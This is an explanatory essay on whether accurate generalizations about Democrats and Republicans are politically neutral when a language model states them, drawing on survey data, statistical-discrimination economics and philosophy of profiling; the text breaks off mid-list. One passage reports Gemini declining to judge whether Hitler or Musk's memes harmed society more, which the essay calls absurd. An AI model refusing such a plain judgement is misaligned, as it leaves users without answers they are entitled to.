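# Accurate generalizations about partisan groups and political neutrality in language models

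## The question and the terms it needs

A partisan group is made up of the people who identify with a political party or vote for it. In the United States, the two large groups are Democrats and Republicans. They have differed over the size of government for nearly half a century, according to Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. They also differ on average in many other opinions and values. Newspapers, teachers and chatbots often describe these differences. Several chatbot makers have advertised political neutrality, but a chatbot can make an accurate statement about Democrats or Republicans and still be accused of taking a side. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what neutrality requires and on what the chatbot said.

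The plain statement "Democrats favour more government spending on services than Republicans do" has a loaded version, "Democrats are big spenders". Similarly, "Republicans score higher than Democrats on questionnaires about group loyalty" has the loaded version "Republicans put loyalty before principle". Survey evidence supports both plain statements. On spending, for instance, Pew Research Center's *Americans see a role for the federal government in many domains*, a survey from April 2025, found that 79% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans preferred a bigger government with more services. The loaded versions claim much more than the findings show, though they look like shorthand for them.

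### What "spending" and "loyalty" can mean

In the plain sentence, "spending" refers to public budgets, but Pew's evidence is narrower. Its interviewers offered a choice between a smaller government with fewer services and a bigger one with more, without naming a sum of money. Budgets also cover more than services. A strong military and secure borders are both expensive, and 97% of Republicans and about nine in ten Democrats hold the federal government responsible for them. Without the words "on services", the sentence makes a claim that the survey question does not settle.

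"Democrats are big spenders" loses much more. A listener could take it to be about Democrats' household spending, their gifts to charity, or the record of Democratic politicians in office. Someone can want larger public services and live frugally, so data on one of these tell us little about the others. The word "big" also implies that Democrats exceed some norm. In November 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 53% of US adults favoured a bigger government and 46% a smaller one, so on this measure most Americans want the supposed excess.

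Politicians' records belong to the party as an organisation, which is different from the partisan group. Researchers also sometimes treat the two as interchangeable. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on survey scales with where language models placed "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". This may do little harm when the comparison is between averages. Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology and their party's*, based on an April 2026 survey, reports that people's average rating of their own ideology is close to their average rating of their party. The distinction matters more for individuals, since only about a quarter of partisans put themselves at exactly the same point as their party.

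"Loyalty" is harder to define. Researchers usually measure it with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), on which people rate how much various considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Loyalty is one of five areas of moral concern, or "foundations", that the questionnaire covers. Talaifar and Swann (2019) group it with authority and purity as a "binding" foundation, one thought to make people sensitive to the needs of the collective. American conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty than liberals, and *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) notes that several teams have replicated this result. "Conservative" and "liberal" describe ideology, which overlaps heavily with party but is not the same thing.

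A question about loyalty also has to be about loyalty to something. One item on the questionnaire, for example, concerns love of country. Harper and Rhodes describe work by Voelkel and Brandt, who varied the group mentioned in the items and found that the link between loyalty and political ideology changed with it. Some of the gap between left and right on loyalty may therefore reflect feelings about the groups mentioned rather than how much each side values loyalty in general.

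Outside the questionnaire, "loyalty" has other meanings. A loyal Republican may be one who always votes for the party, and a loyal customer is one who keeps buying the same brand of truck. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) studied Republicans who supported the Democrat Kamala Harris for president in 2024. They distinguish loyalty as a virtue, loyalty as behaviour that supports the group, and closeness to the group's typical member. Republicans who supported Donald Trump rated the dissenters as less loyal than the dissenters rated themselves. The dissenting group was small (89 people in the first wave), but the disagreement is easy to understand, because several Republican leaders who endorsed Harris described their choice as putting loyalty to country before loyalty to party.

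"Republicans put loyalty before principle" adds a ranking. To support it, a researcher would have to set loyalty against some other principle and record which one people chose, and the loyalty items don't test this. The theory behind the questionnaire also treats loyalty as a moral concern in its own right, alongside care and fairness, so for a high scorer loyalty is one of the principles. Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025) warn in *Estimating moral disagreement in American politics* that the questionnaire has significant limitations, so even the plain sentence needs its cautious wording. The phrase "score higher on questionnaires" stays close to what researchers observed.

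### Four forms of generalization

A group generalization is a statement about what the members of a group are like. The same survey result can be stated in four forms, and each needs different support from the data. A group's base rate for a trait is the share of its members who have that trait.

| Form | Example | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | All Democrats want a bigger government | A base rate of 100% |
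| Majority | Most Democrats want a bigger government | A base rate above 50% |
| Comparison of averages | Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want a bigger government | A higher base rate, or a higher average score, than the other group's |
| Generic | Democrats want a bigger government | Disputed |

Universal statements about partisans are nearly always false. In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,357 US adults into nine types by their political values, ignoring party. Roughly 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican were in types left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats were in types right of centre.

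Majority statements and comparisons can both be true and still leave opposite impressions. In the Pew Research Center survey of April 2025, 52% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats thought the federal government was responsible for ensuring an adequate standard of living for all Americans. So most Republicans think this, but they are much less likely to think it than Democrats. Writers will choose the majority statement or the comparison depending on whether they want to stress agreement or conflict. A bare comparison also doesn't show the size of the gap, since it would be true whether the gap was two percentage points or fifty.

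Philosophers have not settled what makes a generic true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* discusses difficult cases. For example, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although more than 80% of books are. Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, describes a family of theories on which a generic is true when sufficiently many members have the property, but it is difficult to specify how many are sufficient.

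Under Cohen's earlier proposal, a generalization can be true in two ways. On the absolute reading, "Republicans value loyalty" is true if a randomly chosen Republican is more likely than not to value it. On the relative reading, it is true if that Republican is more likely to value it than a randomly chosen Democrat. A speaker can therefore use the sentence to make a claim about most Republicans or to compare them with Democrats, and can switch to one reading when challenged on the other.

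Cohen also requires the probability to hold in every salient subdivision of the kind. "Bees are sterile" fails this condition because queens are fertile, even though most bees are sterile. Partisan groups have salient subdivisions too. Kiley and colleagues describe nine types, and 53% of the most combative type on the right like it when politicians they agree with humiliate opponents, compared with 5% of another right-leaning type. "Republicans enjoy seeing opponents humiliated" would therefore probably fail Cohen's condition, whatever the overall comparison with Democrats showed. But ordinary speakers don't seem to apply the condition. In an experiment by Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adults readily accepted generics about a property that only one subdivision had.

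That looseness is one reason generics matter in politics. Americans think the public is more ideologically divided than it is. In *Generically partisan*, Novoa, Echelbarger and colleagues (2023) propose that this may be partly because people readily generalize about groups from inconsistent evidence.

An accurate generalization states a quantity or comparison that matches the best available data on the group. Readers can check claims about percentages, majorities and comparisons this way. A generic statement gives no quantity, so nobody can check it until the speaker explains which reading they intend.

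### Traits that define a party and traits that don't

Policy views partly define a party. Candidates campaign on them and many voters choose a party because of them, so "Democrats favour more government spending on services" is close to what a Democratic candidate might put on a leaflet. A party's supporters may also be statistically more likely to prefer one supermarket over another, but that preference is incidental. Nobody joined the party because of it, and people mention it mainly to convey what sort of people the party's supporters are.

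Some evidence supports the distinction. In *The Partisan Next Door*, Busby, Howat and colleagues (2021) used surveys, experiments and people's own words to study how Americans picture ordinary party supporters. Some people think of supporters' personal traits, others think of the social groups that make up each party, and others think of political issues. People who thought about traits tended to be the most polarized, while thinking about issues reduced polarization. Talk about partisans may therefore polarize people less when it keeps to policy.

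The word "partly" matters because party labels divide people more cleanly than their policy views do. In *A political spectrograph* (2026), only 7 of 231 Republican respondents placed themselves left of the ideological centre, and only 10 of 392 Democrats placed themselves right of it. When the researchers instead averaged people's agreement with particular policy stances, the two groups overlapped, and the Republicans came out as only weakly conservative. Party membership also doesn't depend on any single view. In 2025, for example, a fifth of Democrats told Pew that they preferred a smaller government.

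Group loyalty is harder to classify. It is more closely related to politics than a choice of supermarket is, but it isn't a policy, and probably few people registered as Republicans to express it. A statement about group loyalty describes people's character, so it is more personal than a statement about budgets, even when the data behind both are equally good.

### Where a language model comes in

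A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting the numbers inside the program until its predictions fit the text. Whatever people have written about Democrats and Republicans, including survey reports and insults, can affect those numbers. Jeoung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested got the direction of party differences right but overstated their size. The developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which favour some ways of handling political questions over others. Finally, the company that runs the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. A single line in it, such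 as an instruction not to generalize about voters, can change the answer without any new training. A slanted sentence about Republicans could come from any of these stages, and a reader has no easy way to tell which. A columnist who often uses the phrase "big spenders" reaches only that column's readers, but a model that often produces the phrase can repeat it to everyone who asks a similar question. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on research with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans, or tens of millions of people, already ask ChatGPT about politics.

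### Three possible answers

One possible definition of neutrality counts any true statement as neutral. If Democrats do favour more spending on services, a chatbot that says so is not being partisan, and anyone who objects is disputing the data. Outsiders can check such statements against a survey, and the definition quickly rules out the loaded sentences because they claim more than the evidence supports. It has more trouble with a chatbot that says nothing false but answers every question about Republicans with their least flattering averages and every question about Democrats with their most flattering ones.

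Cases like that suggest a more demanding answer, that generalizations must be true but can still be partisan in their selection and wording. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, defends a similar view about generics. Suppose that most women, in present social circumstances, defer to men on important decisions. "Women are submissive" might then count as true, yet saying it would invite hearers to conclude that women are submissive by nature. This argument may not carry over to partisans. Haslanger is concerned with groups that people believe share a deep nature, and with generics that help to keep those groups oppressed, and party supporters may not fit either description. The need for truth is easier to defend. *AI's Political Architecture* recalls that in February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini declined to judge whether Adolf Hitler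 or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, which was even-handed but absurd. This more demanding answer still lacks a standard for fair selection, and people who disagree about politics may well disagree about what that standard should be.

The most cautious rule for a neutral speaker is to avoid characterising partisans at all, but this would exclude even poll percentages, which are also group generalizations. A chatbot that followed the rule strictly could not tell a student which party's voters want larger public services. There is still a reason for caution, because Kiley and colleagues found that most Americans in both party coalitions are neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative. Almost any sentence that begins with "Democrats" or "Republicans" therefore misdescribes many people.

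## What economic theory says about using true group averages

Economists have mostly used hiring to work out what happens when someone judges an individual by an accurate group average. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see a test score, which is an imperfect guide, and may also know the average productivity of the applicant's group. Statistical discrimination means treating an individual differently because of a true or believed average of the individual's group. In taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes dealing with the group's members. Statistical discrimination requires no dislike, so the theory helps address whether true beliefs about Democrats and Republicans can lead to unfair treatment when nobody is hostile.

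Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, took a difference between groups as given and described how employers would use it. Kenneth Arrow showed a year later that employers' expectations could create the difference. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated Phelps's argument as a short formula that applies equally well to political opinions and job skills.

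### Two people who say the same thing

Suppose an observer wants to estimate how much someone supports government spending, on a scale from 0 to 100. The observer hears the person make a remark and scores it on that scale. This score is the signal, s. It equals the person's true position plus some random error, because people phrase things badly or exaggerate for effect. The observer also knows the average position of the person's group, g. If true positions and errors both follow a bell curve, and the errors are unrelated to the positions, the best estimate is:

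estimate = b × s + (1 − b) × (mean of group g)

Here b is the signal's reliability, the share of the variance in signals within the group that comes from real differences between people rather than error. If true positions and errors each have a variance of 100, then b is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5.

Now take invented averages of 60 for Democrats and 50 for Republicans. A Democrat and a Republican each make a remark that scores 55. With b at 0.5, the estimate for the Democrat is 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 60 = 57.5. For the Republican it is 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 50 = 52.5. They said the same thing, and the observer concludes that the Democrat supports spending more. The size of the difference depends on b:

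| Reliability of the signal (b) | Estimate for the Democrat | Estimate for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the remark is pure noise) | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| 1 (the remark is a perfect guide) | 55 | 55 |

The observer's reasoning is correct. More Democrats hold positions slightly above 55 than slightly below it, so a Democrat whose remark scores 55 has probably understated their support a little. More Republicans hold positions slightly below 55, so a Republican with the same score has probably overstated theirs a little. An observer who ignored party and gave both people 55 would, on average, put such Democrats 2.5 points too low and such Republicans 2.5 points too high.

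The formula can treat groups differently even when their averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 55, but b is 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other. A person whose remark scores 75 gets an estimate of 71 in the first group and 63 in the second. Aigner and Cain considered unequal reliability more realistic than some of Phelps's assumptions, and cited evidence that a college admissions test predicted grades less well for black students than for white students. Similarly, an observer who knows one party's vocabulary much better than the other's might read the less familiar party's remarks less reliably, which would make its members seem more alike than they are.

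### Who bears the errors

Every estimate in the table is the best one available, but the average error is larger for people whose positions are further from their party's mean. If a Republican's true position is 60, their remarks will average 60, so with b at 0.5 the estimates will average 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55, which is five points too low. For a Republican at 70, the estimates will average ten points too low, and for one at 50, the group's mean, they will be correct on average. The method is accurate in the sense that the errors cancel out across all Republicans.

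A Democrat whose true position is 60 gets estimates that average 60, while a Republican with the same position gets estimates with a different average. Aigner and Cain noticed the same effect among workers and called it "profoundly disturbing", but they did not count it as economic discrimination. They defined such discrimination as paying a group out of proportion to its average productivity, and here average pay matches average productivity. They added that employers who paid both groups equally for equal test scores would be discriminating against the group with the higher average productivity.

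When the group means differ and the signal is imperfect, an observer cannot meet two reasonable standards at once. The first is to be right on average about everyone in a given group who makes a given remark. The second is to give the same average estimate to people who hold the same view, whatever their group. Better information reduces the conflict, and Aigner and Cain expected the inequality among workers to shrink as employers learned more about them. They also conceded that legal definitions of discrimination need not follow economic ones, and that pay in line with expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy.

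Decisions with a cut-off make the problem worse. If a campaign for a new library visits only people whose estimated support is above 55, it will visit the Democrat and skip the Republican who made the same remark, although their estimates are only five points apart. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which two groups have the same range of ability, but a test measures one group perfectly and gives employers no information about the other. An employer who hires only people predicted to be above average will take half of the first group and nobody from the second.

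The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging someone by a group's average characteristics rather than by the person's own. Aigner and Cain replied by questioning whether a test score is really a person's "own" characteristic, since an employer who relies on one is using the average performance of everybody with that score. Similarly, a political remark is evidence of a person's other views only because of what other people who say such things tend to believe. This weakens the objection that an observer should judge people only by their own characteristics, and with it the idea that party is a uniquely suspect kind of evidence, but it does not show that all kinds of evidence are equally fair to use. Philosophers have other objections to acting on averages, which do not depend on how the errors are distributed.

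### Beliefs that make themselves true

Arrow treated group averages as partly the result of how people behave towards the group, whereas the discussion so far has taken them as fixed. Coate and Loury (1993) developed his idea in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, using a model with two groups of workers who start out identical.

In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training that would qualify them for a better job. The cost varies from person to person, but the range of costs is the same in both groups. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect signal of whether the worker is qualified. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified, they demand a stronger signal from that group before giving anyone the better job. Training is then less likely to get members of that group the better job, so fewer of them train, which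 confirms the employers' expectation.

The employers' belief is accurate and fits all their experience, but it does not show what the group is capable of, because the same workers would have trained at a higher rate if employers had expected more of them. Coate and Loury point out that people who see the resulting gap may mistakenly attribute it to inherent limitations of the group. Both sides would be better off with the more optimistic belief, but no one can bring about that change alone, not even an employer who understands the process. Workers choose whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's fairer standard does not change their incentives.

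Government action doesn't always work either. Coate and Loury consider a rule that makes employers give the better job to both groups at the same rate. Under some conditions this ends the stereotype, but under others employers comply by lowering the standard for the group they think less of, which can also weaken that group's incentive to train, and the belief survives. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) created statistical discrimination in laboratory labour markets and then subsidised firms for hiring workers from the disadvantaged group. The subsidies almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but discrimination returned to its initial level after they ended, although the effects of long subsidies lasted somewhat longer. Participants' beliefs were slow to change, which helps explain why discrimination returned.

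It is unclear how far this applies to parties. People can leave a party much more easily than they can change their race or sex, so the same result might come about in a different way. If everyone says that Democrats want a bigger government, some Democrats who want a smaller one may stop calling themselves Democrats, which would move the average towards the description. Candidates who assume that Republicans have no interest in public services may also never try to persuade them. The hiring models suggest these possibilities, but they are not findings about voters. Because of these possibilities, an accurate average describes a group under present conditions and does not support the claim that "Republicans are naturally like that".

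### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

Phelps and Arrow both assumed that employers have correct beliefs about group averages. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption by arguing that employers who consistently misjudge a group will pay the wrong wages and lose business to rivals who judge better, so mistaken beliefs should not last in a competitive market. They thought mistaken beliefs explained lasting discrimination even less well than prejudice did, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction from discriminating.

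*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) argues that mistaken beliefs are common and can persist, for example when people get little feedback on their decisions. Such beliefs seem especially likely to persist in politics, because a voter who misjudges the other party usually loses nothing and may never find out, whereas an employer who misjudges workers may lose money.

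Bohren and colleagues use the term "inaccurate statistical discrimination" for treating individuals differently because of a false belief about their group. Suppose the observer in the worked example believes that Democrats average 65 and Republicans 45, when the true averages are still 60 and 50. The observer's estimates for the two people whose remarks scored 55 are now 60 and 50. The gap has grown from five points to ten, even though the observer applies the formula correctly and doesn't dislike anyone.

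To a researcher, this can look just like prejudice. A researcher who knew the true averages could explain five of the ten points as accurate statistical discrimination. If the researcher assumed that the observer knew the averages too, the other five would look like hostility to one of the groups. Bohren and colleagues prove that the usual method, which compares people's decisions with the true outcomes for each group, cannot distinguish false beliefs from dislike. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination that ten leading journals published between 1990 and 2018, 49 tested whether it came from taste or belief, and only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

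One better method is to ask people what they believe about each group and compare the answers with the data. Another is to give people more signals of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. As the signals accumulate, beliefs about the group matter less, so researchers can see how much of the difference in treatment comes from preference, though not which belief was wrong. A third is to tell people the true averages. People who were merely misinformed should then change their behaviour, but those whose false belief was a cover for dislike probably won't.

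Bohren and colleagues tried this in a hiring experiment. Some participants answered a series of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw 20 of their profiles, which listed country, gender and age among details such as favourite drinks, and said how much they would pay to hire each person. They offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men. The Americans had done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference was not statistically significant. Women had done worse than men, by more than the difference in wage offers. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse than Indians, and women to do only slightly worse than men. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate, without asking about them, would have concluded that they were prejudiced against Americans and men, but the errors in their beliefs explained most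 of the apparent prejudice in favour of Indians. The experimenters then gave employers the true averages and asked for offers to ten more workers, and the offers moved significantly in the direction the averages implied.

The task was artificial, and employers had little reason to defend their views, so it may overstate how readily partisans would update their beliefs. The same logic still applies when someone overstates a difference between Republicans and Democrats, because we can't tell from the error alone whether the speaker is biased or badly informed.

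### How a true difference becomes a stereotype

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory of why false beliefs about groups tend to get the direction of a difference right and its size wrong. It builds on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge by representativeness. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common in that group than in a comparison group, even if most members lack it. When people think about the group, representative traits come to mind first, and people give them too much weight.

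Their main example is the belief that people in Florida are elderly. Only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the rest of the United States. But Florida differs most from other states in its share of people over 65, so that group dominates people's picture of the state.

A trait's representativeness is the share of the group that has it divided by the share of the comparison group that has it. In Pew's April 2025 survey, Democrats were about 1.6 times as likely as Republicans to think the government is responsible for an adequate standard of living, and about 3.3 times as likely to prefer a bigger government with more services. The two views are almost equally common among Democrats, but under this theory the preference for bigger government will be far more prominent in people's idea of a Democrat.

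The comparison group therefore matters, and Bordalo and colleagues tested this with cartoons. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants wrongly picked the less common colour as the most common. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, 46% made the equivalent mistake, even though the girls' shirts were unchanged. Results varied across other versions of the experiment, but the pooled data from similar designs showed an effect in the same direction.

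For traits that people can place on a scale, the theory leads to a simple equation. It uses a number, gamma, for the strength of the distortion:

believed mean of a group = (1 + gamma) × (the group's true mean) − gamma × (the other group's true mean)

People start from the group's true mean and shift it away from the other group's mean by gamma times the true gap. If gamma is zero, beliefs are accurate. If the groups don't differ, there is nothing to exaggerate, which is why Bordalo and colleagues say that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". With true means of 60 for Democrats and 50 for Republicans and a gamma of 0.5, the believed means are 1.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 50 = 65 and 1.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 60 = 45, which are the observer's false beliefs in the earlier example. The believed gap is always (1 + 2 × gamma) times the true one, so here it is 20 points instead of 10.

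Bordalo and colleagues checked the equation against two sets of American data. One came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, on which some people gave their own answers and others guessed the answers of a typical liberal or conservative. The other came from the American National Election Studies, long-running surveys that ask about issues such as government spending and services. People overstated the gap between left and right in 109 of 111 comparisons, counting each issue in each year separately. The average overstatement was 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points.

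The election surveys are the weaker evidence because respondents placed the Democratic and Republican parties, and the researchers compared these placements with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. Some of the apparent exaggeration could therefore reflect a real difference between politicians and the public. But the questionnaire asked about typical people, and the overstatement there was slightly larger, at 0.66 points. For example, conservatives' own answers on the importance of caring for someone weak or vulnerable averaged 4.21 out of 6, while other people's guesses about them averaged 3.15.

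The equation predicts the direction of the effects better than their size. It implies that the weight on a group's own mean should be 1 plus gamma and the weight on the other group's mean should be minus gamma. For beliefs about conservatives in the questionnaire data, the estimated weights were 1.02 and −0.35. Still, the negative weight means that the more liberal the liberals were on an issue, the more conservative people thought the conservatives were, which should not happen if people simply know each group's average.

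Liberals and conservatives both exaggerated in this way, so the exaggeration doesn't indicate which side someone is on. A speaker who applied the same gamma to both parties would treat them evenly but describe both inaccurately. Jeoung and colleagues later applied the same equation to language models.

### Stating an average and acting on one

All the discrimination models end with a decision about a particular person, such as whom to hire or what to pay. A chatbot that answers "Which party's voters want more government spending?" by reporting averages of 60 and 50 makes no such decision. It doesn't discount any individual's remark because of party, so it hasn't statistically discriminated against anyone. The relevant test is whether the figures are right, which in the stereotype model means whether gamma is zero.

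The theory applies again when the question is about an individual. Suppose a user asks whether a Republican neighbour would sign a petition for a larger library budget. A chatbot that answers "probably not" is profiling, because it uses party to predict what one person would do, and an atypical neighbour bears the consequences of the error. The same is true if a chatbot guesses a user's party and adjusts its answers accordingly.

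A group average reported by a chatbot can also affect individuals indirectly, because listeners decide how much weight to give it. Someone who hears that Republicans average 50 might treat every Republican as a 50, which amounts to setting b to zero and ignoring what each one says. Knowing the spread makes this less tempting. With the variance of 100 used earlier, a randomly chosen Republican would support spending more than a randomly chosen Democrat about 24% of the time. A generic such as "Democrats want more spending" gives neither the averages nor the spread, so listeners fill in both from what they already believe.

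Refusing to state averages also has a downside, because it leaves listeners with their existing beliefs, which are often exaggerated. In the hiring experiment, telling employers the true averages made their offers more accurate. If an observer who believed the averages were 65 and 45 learned that they were 60 and 50, the observer's estimates for the two people who made the same remark would move from 60 and 50 to 57.5 and 52.5. The gap between the estimates would halve, and the remaining five points would be accurate statistical discrimination.

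## Whether an accurate generalization can wrong someone

Even the best available estimate of a Republican's support for public spending can be lower than the estimate for a Democrat who made the same remark, and the Republican may feel this is unfair. Philosophers have debated this kind of complaint mainly in the context of racial profiling, in which police stop or search people partly because of their race. Party differs from race in ways that affect nearly every argument, so each one needs checking before anyone applies it to Democrats and Republicans.

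Racial profiling often involves bad statistics, prejudice or police violence, any of which would make it wrong. In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, Mogensen therefore follows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in asking about "unalloyed" profiling, where the statistics are accurate, the officers are unprejudiced and behave acceptably, the laws are just, and crime falls as a result. Many people would probably still object. In a 2004 Gallup poll that Mogensen cites, 67% of Americans said that police may never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding which motorists to stop. The political equivalent of this kind of profiling is an inference that someone draws from a good survey, without hostility to either party.

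### The case for generalizing

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, argues that broad judgments about groups are not usually immoral, though even statistically sound ones must sometimes give way to justice. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he points out that insurers make all their decisions by generalizing about groups, and that most people accept the result when they buy car insurance. According to *Generalizing Disability*, a review of his book, he also considers such classifications inevitable. This part of his defence applies easily to politics. A volunteer with one evening and 500 doors to knock on has to guess who might be persuadable, and party registration helps with that guess.

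It is less clear who should bear the harm from wrong guesses. Times Higher Education's *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it* (2005), another review of Schauer, considers England football supporters. Suppose they are more likely to be violent at international games than other teams' supporters, and other countries respond by banning English people from watching. The law-abiding majority chose to support England, but they did not choose to be held responsible for the violent minority. The ban also applies to English people rather than England supporters, and nobody chose to be English.

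In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Risse and Zeckhauser defend generalizing about race in policing, where it is hardest to accept. They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes at higher rates, and that stopping members of those groups more often prevents more crime than other uses of the same police resources. In one illustration, 10% of a group engages in an illegal activity, compared with 5% of the whole population. Police who search only the group catch twice as many offenders per search as they would by searching the whole population at random. Nine out of ten people they search are still innocent, so Risse and Zeckhauser have to explain why these innocent people have no decisive complaint.

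Risse and Zeckhauser reply that most of the harm of profiling is "expressive", meaning that it occurs primarily because of harm attached to other practices. For example, if a shop takes 45 minutes to process a credit application, a white customer probably sees incompetence, while a black customer who has met racism elsewhere may conclude that race caused the delay and be hurt more by the same wait. They think police stops work similarly. They conjecture that nobody would find profiling offensive in a society like the United States but without racism, and say that young men hardly ever seem to resent the extra attention they get from police. They therefore count only the harm that profiling adds to the harm of existing racism. They believe this added harm is modest, but admit that they cannot prove it. Mogensen finds this implausible and cites reasons for doubt from the philosophers Annabelle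 Lever and Benjamin Eidelson.

Lippert-Rasmussen's reply concerns who is entitled to make the argument. He applies the philosopher G. A. Cohen's test of whether any member of a society could put the argument for a policy to any other member. A kidnapper can correctly tell parents that children belong with their parents and that a ransom will bring theirs home. But the kidnapper made the ransom necessary, so he is in no position to recommend paying it. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that the case for profiling black Americans fails in the same way, since the white majority bears responsibility for conditions that raise the crime rate. Bou-Habib (2011), in *Racial Profiling and Background Injustice*, finds problems with accounts based on responsibility and with accounts based on expressive harm. He thinks background injustice matters because it means that people whom police stop cannot avoid looking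 demeaned to onlookers.

Someone who says "Republicans mostly want smaller government, so I won't ask my Republican neighbour to sign" easily passes Cohen's test. Democrats did not impose that preference on Republicans, who readily state it themselves. The test would be harder to pass if one side had caused the trait. Suppose a governing party barred its opponents from public jobs for twenty years and then observed that opposition supporters have little administrative experience. The observation would be accurate, but the governing party could not decently use it against them.

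Risse and Zeckhauser also limit their argument to police work, where security is at stake and officers must often decide quickly or deal with large numbers of people. Guessing a stranger's politics rarely protects anybody, and one can usually ask instead. So profiling by party probably does less harm in the United States than profiling by race, but there is also much less to justify it.

### Treating people as individuals

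A common objection to profiling is that it fails to treat people as individuals. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, use the example of Muhammad, who applies to a college. The head of admissions glances at his CV and discards it because Muhammad's name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Most people would agree that this wrongs Muhammad, but it is hard to say what treating him as an individual requires. It cannot forbid all generalizing, because a father who rushes into an emergency room and grabs the first person in a white coat relies on a stereotype about doctors without wronging the doctor. Munch and Knudsen credit the philosopher Erin Beeghly, among others, with pointing out that such cases are a problem for the objection.

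Lippert-Rasmussen's definition avoids the problem. On his view, one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment draws on all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or otherwise. The head of admissions fails this test because he ignored the CV in front of him. Treating someone as an individual can include using group averages, but not relying on them alone when other relevant information is reasonably available. Eidelson objects that this definition turns a complaint about a particular kind of disrespect into a general duty to be careful with evidence.

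In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) agrees that the requirement allows generalization from experience, but he bases it on respect for people's autonomy. Roughly, an observer should give weight to how people have shaped their own lives and not treat their future choices as already settled. He later argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that even racial inferences need not be disrespectful, and that respect can sometimes require them.

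Party affiliation fits Eidelson's account unusually well. Registering as a Republican or putting a campaign sign in the front garden is a deliberate choice, and it is evidence about a person's values in a way that skin colour is not. A canvasser who ignored the sign would be ignoring something its owner chose to make public. The observer becomes disrespectful when he assumes that party determines all of the person's other views, for instance by deciding that a Republican who argues for a larger library budget must be confused or insincere.

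Munch and Knudsen propose that the requirement is about agency, meaning people's capacity to act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. On their account, a statistic is suitable evidence about what someone will do if a plausible causal story connects it to those beliefs, desires or intentions. The white coat meets this test because being a doctor explains both wearing the coat and helping sick children, but Muhammad's name does not. Among party statistics, those about policy meet it best, since wanting more public services is a reason to become a Democrat. A preference for one supermarket might only reflect where Democrats live, in which case it would be weak evidence of any Democrat's intentions.

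Their account also covers the opposite mistake, overlooking that people sometimes act through a group. In one of their cases, a conservative union of African American students votes against a university's diversity policy and says so on its website. The union sends four students to meet the dean. They personally support the policy but have come to express the union's view. The dean, who has read the website, opens the meeting by saying that a group like theirs will surely appreciate the policy. The dean is wrong about the union, which has its own decision procedure and position, and the students' private opinions don't excuse the mistake.

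A political party is a union of this kind, with officers, votes and a platform, while the millions of people who identify with it have no procedure for making decisions together. So it is reasonable to hold a party organisation to its platform whatever its voters think, but it is a mistake to attribute the platform to a particular voter or to blame one voter for what the party's leaders did. Munch and Knudsen mention a real example of the same error, in which Muslims are blamed collectively for the acts of particular Muslims.

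### What choosing a party changes

People can join a party and leave it, and this seems to be the most important difference between party and race. Mogensen's own account of profiling depends on it. He argues that it is wrong to some degree, though other reasons may outweigh the wrong, to treat someone worse than others when three conditions hold:

- the treatment involves a judgment about what the person merits or deserves, and the judgment relies on some trait;
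- the person is not responsible for having the trait;
- the person is not responsible for the fact that others use the trait in this way.

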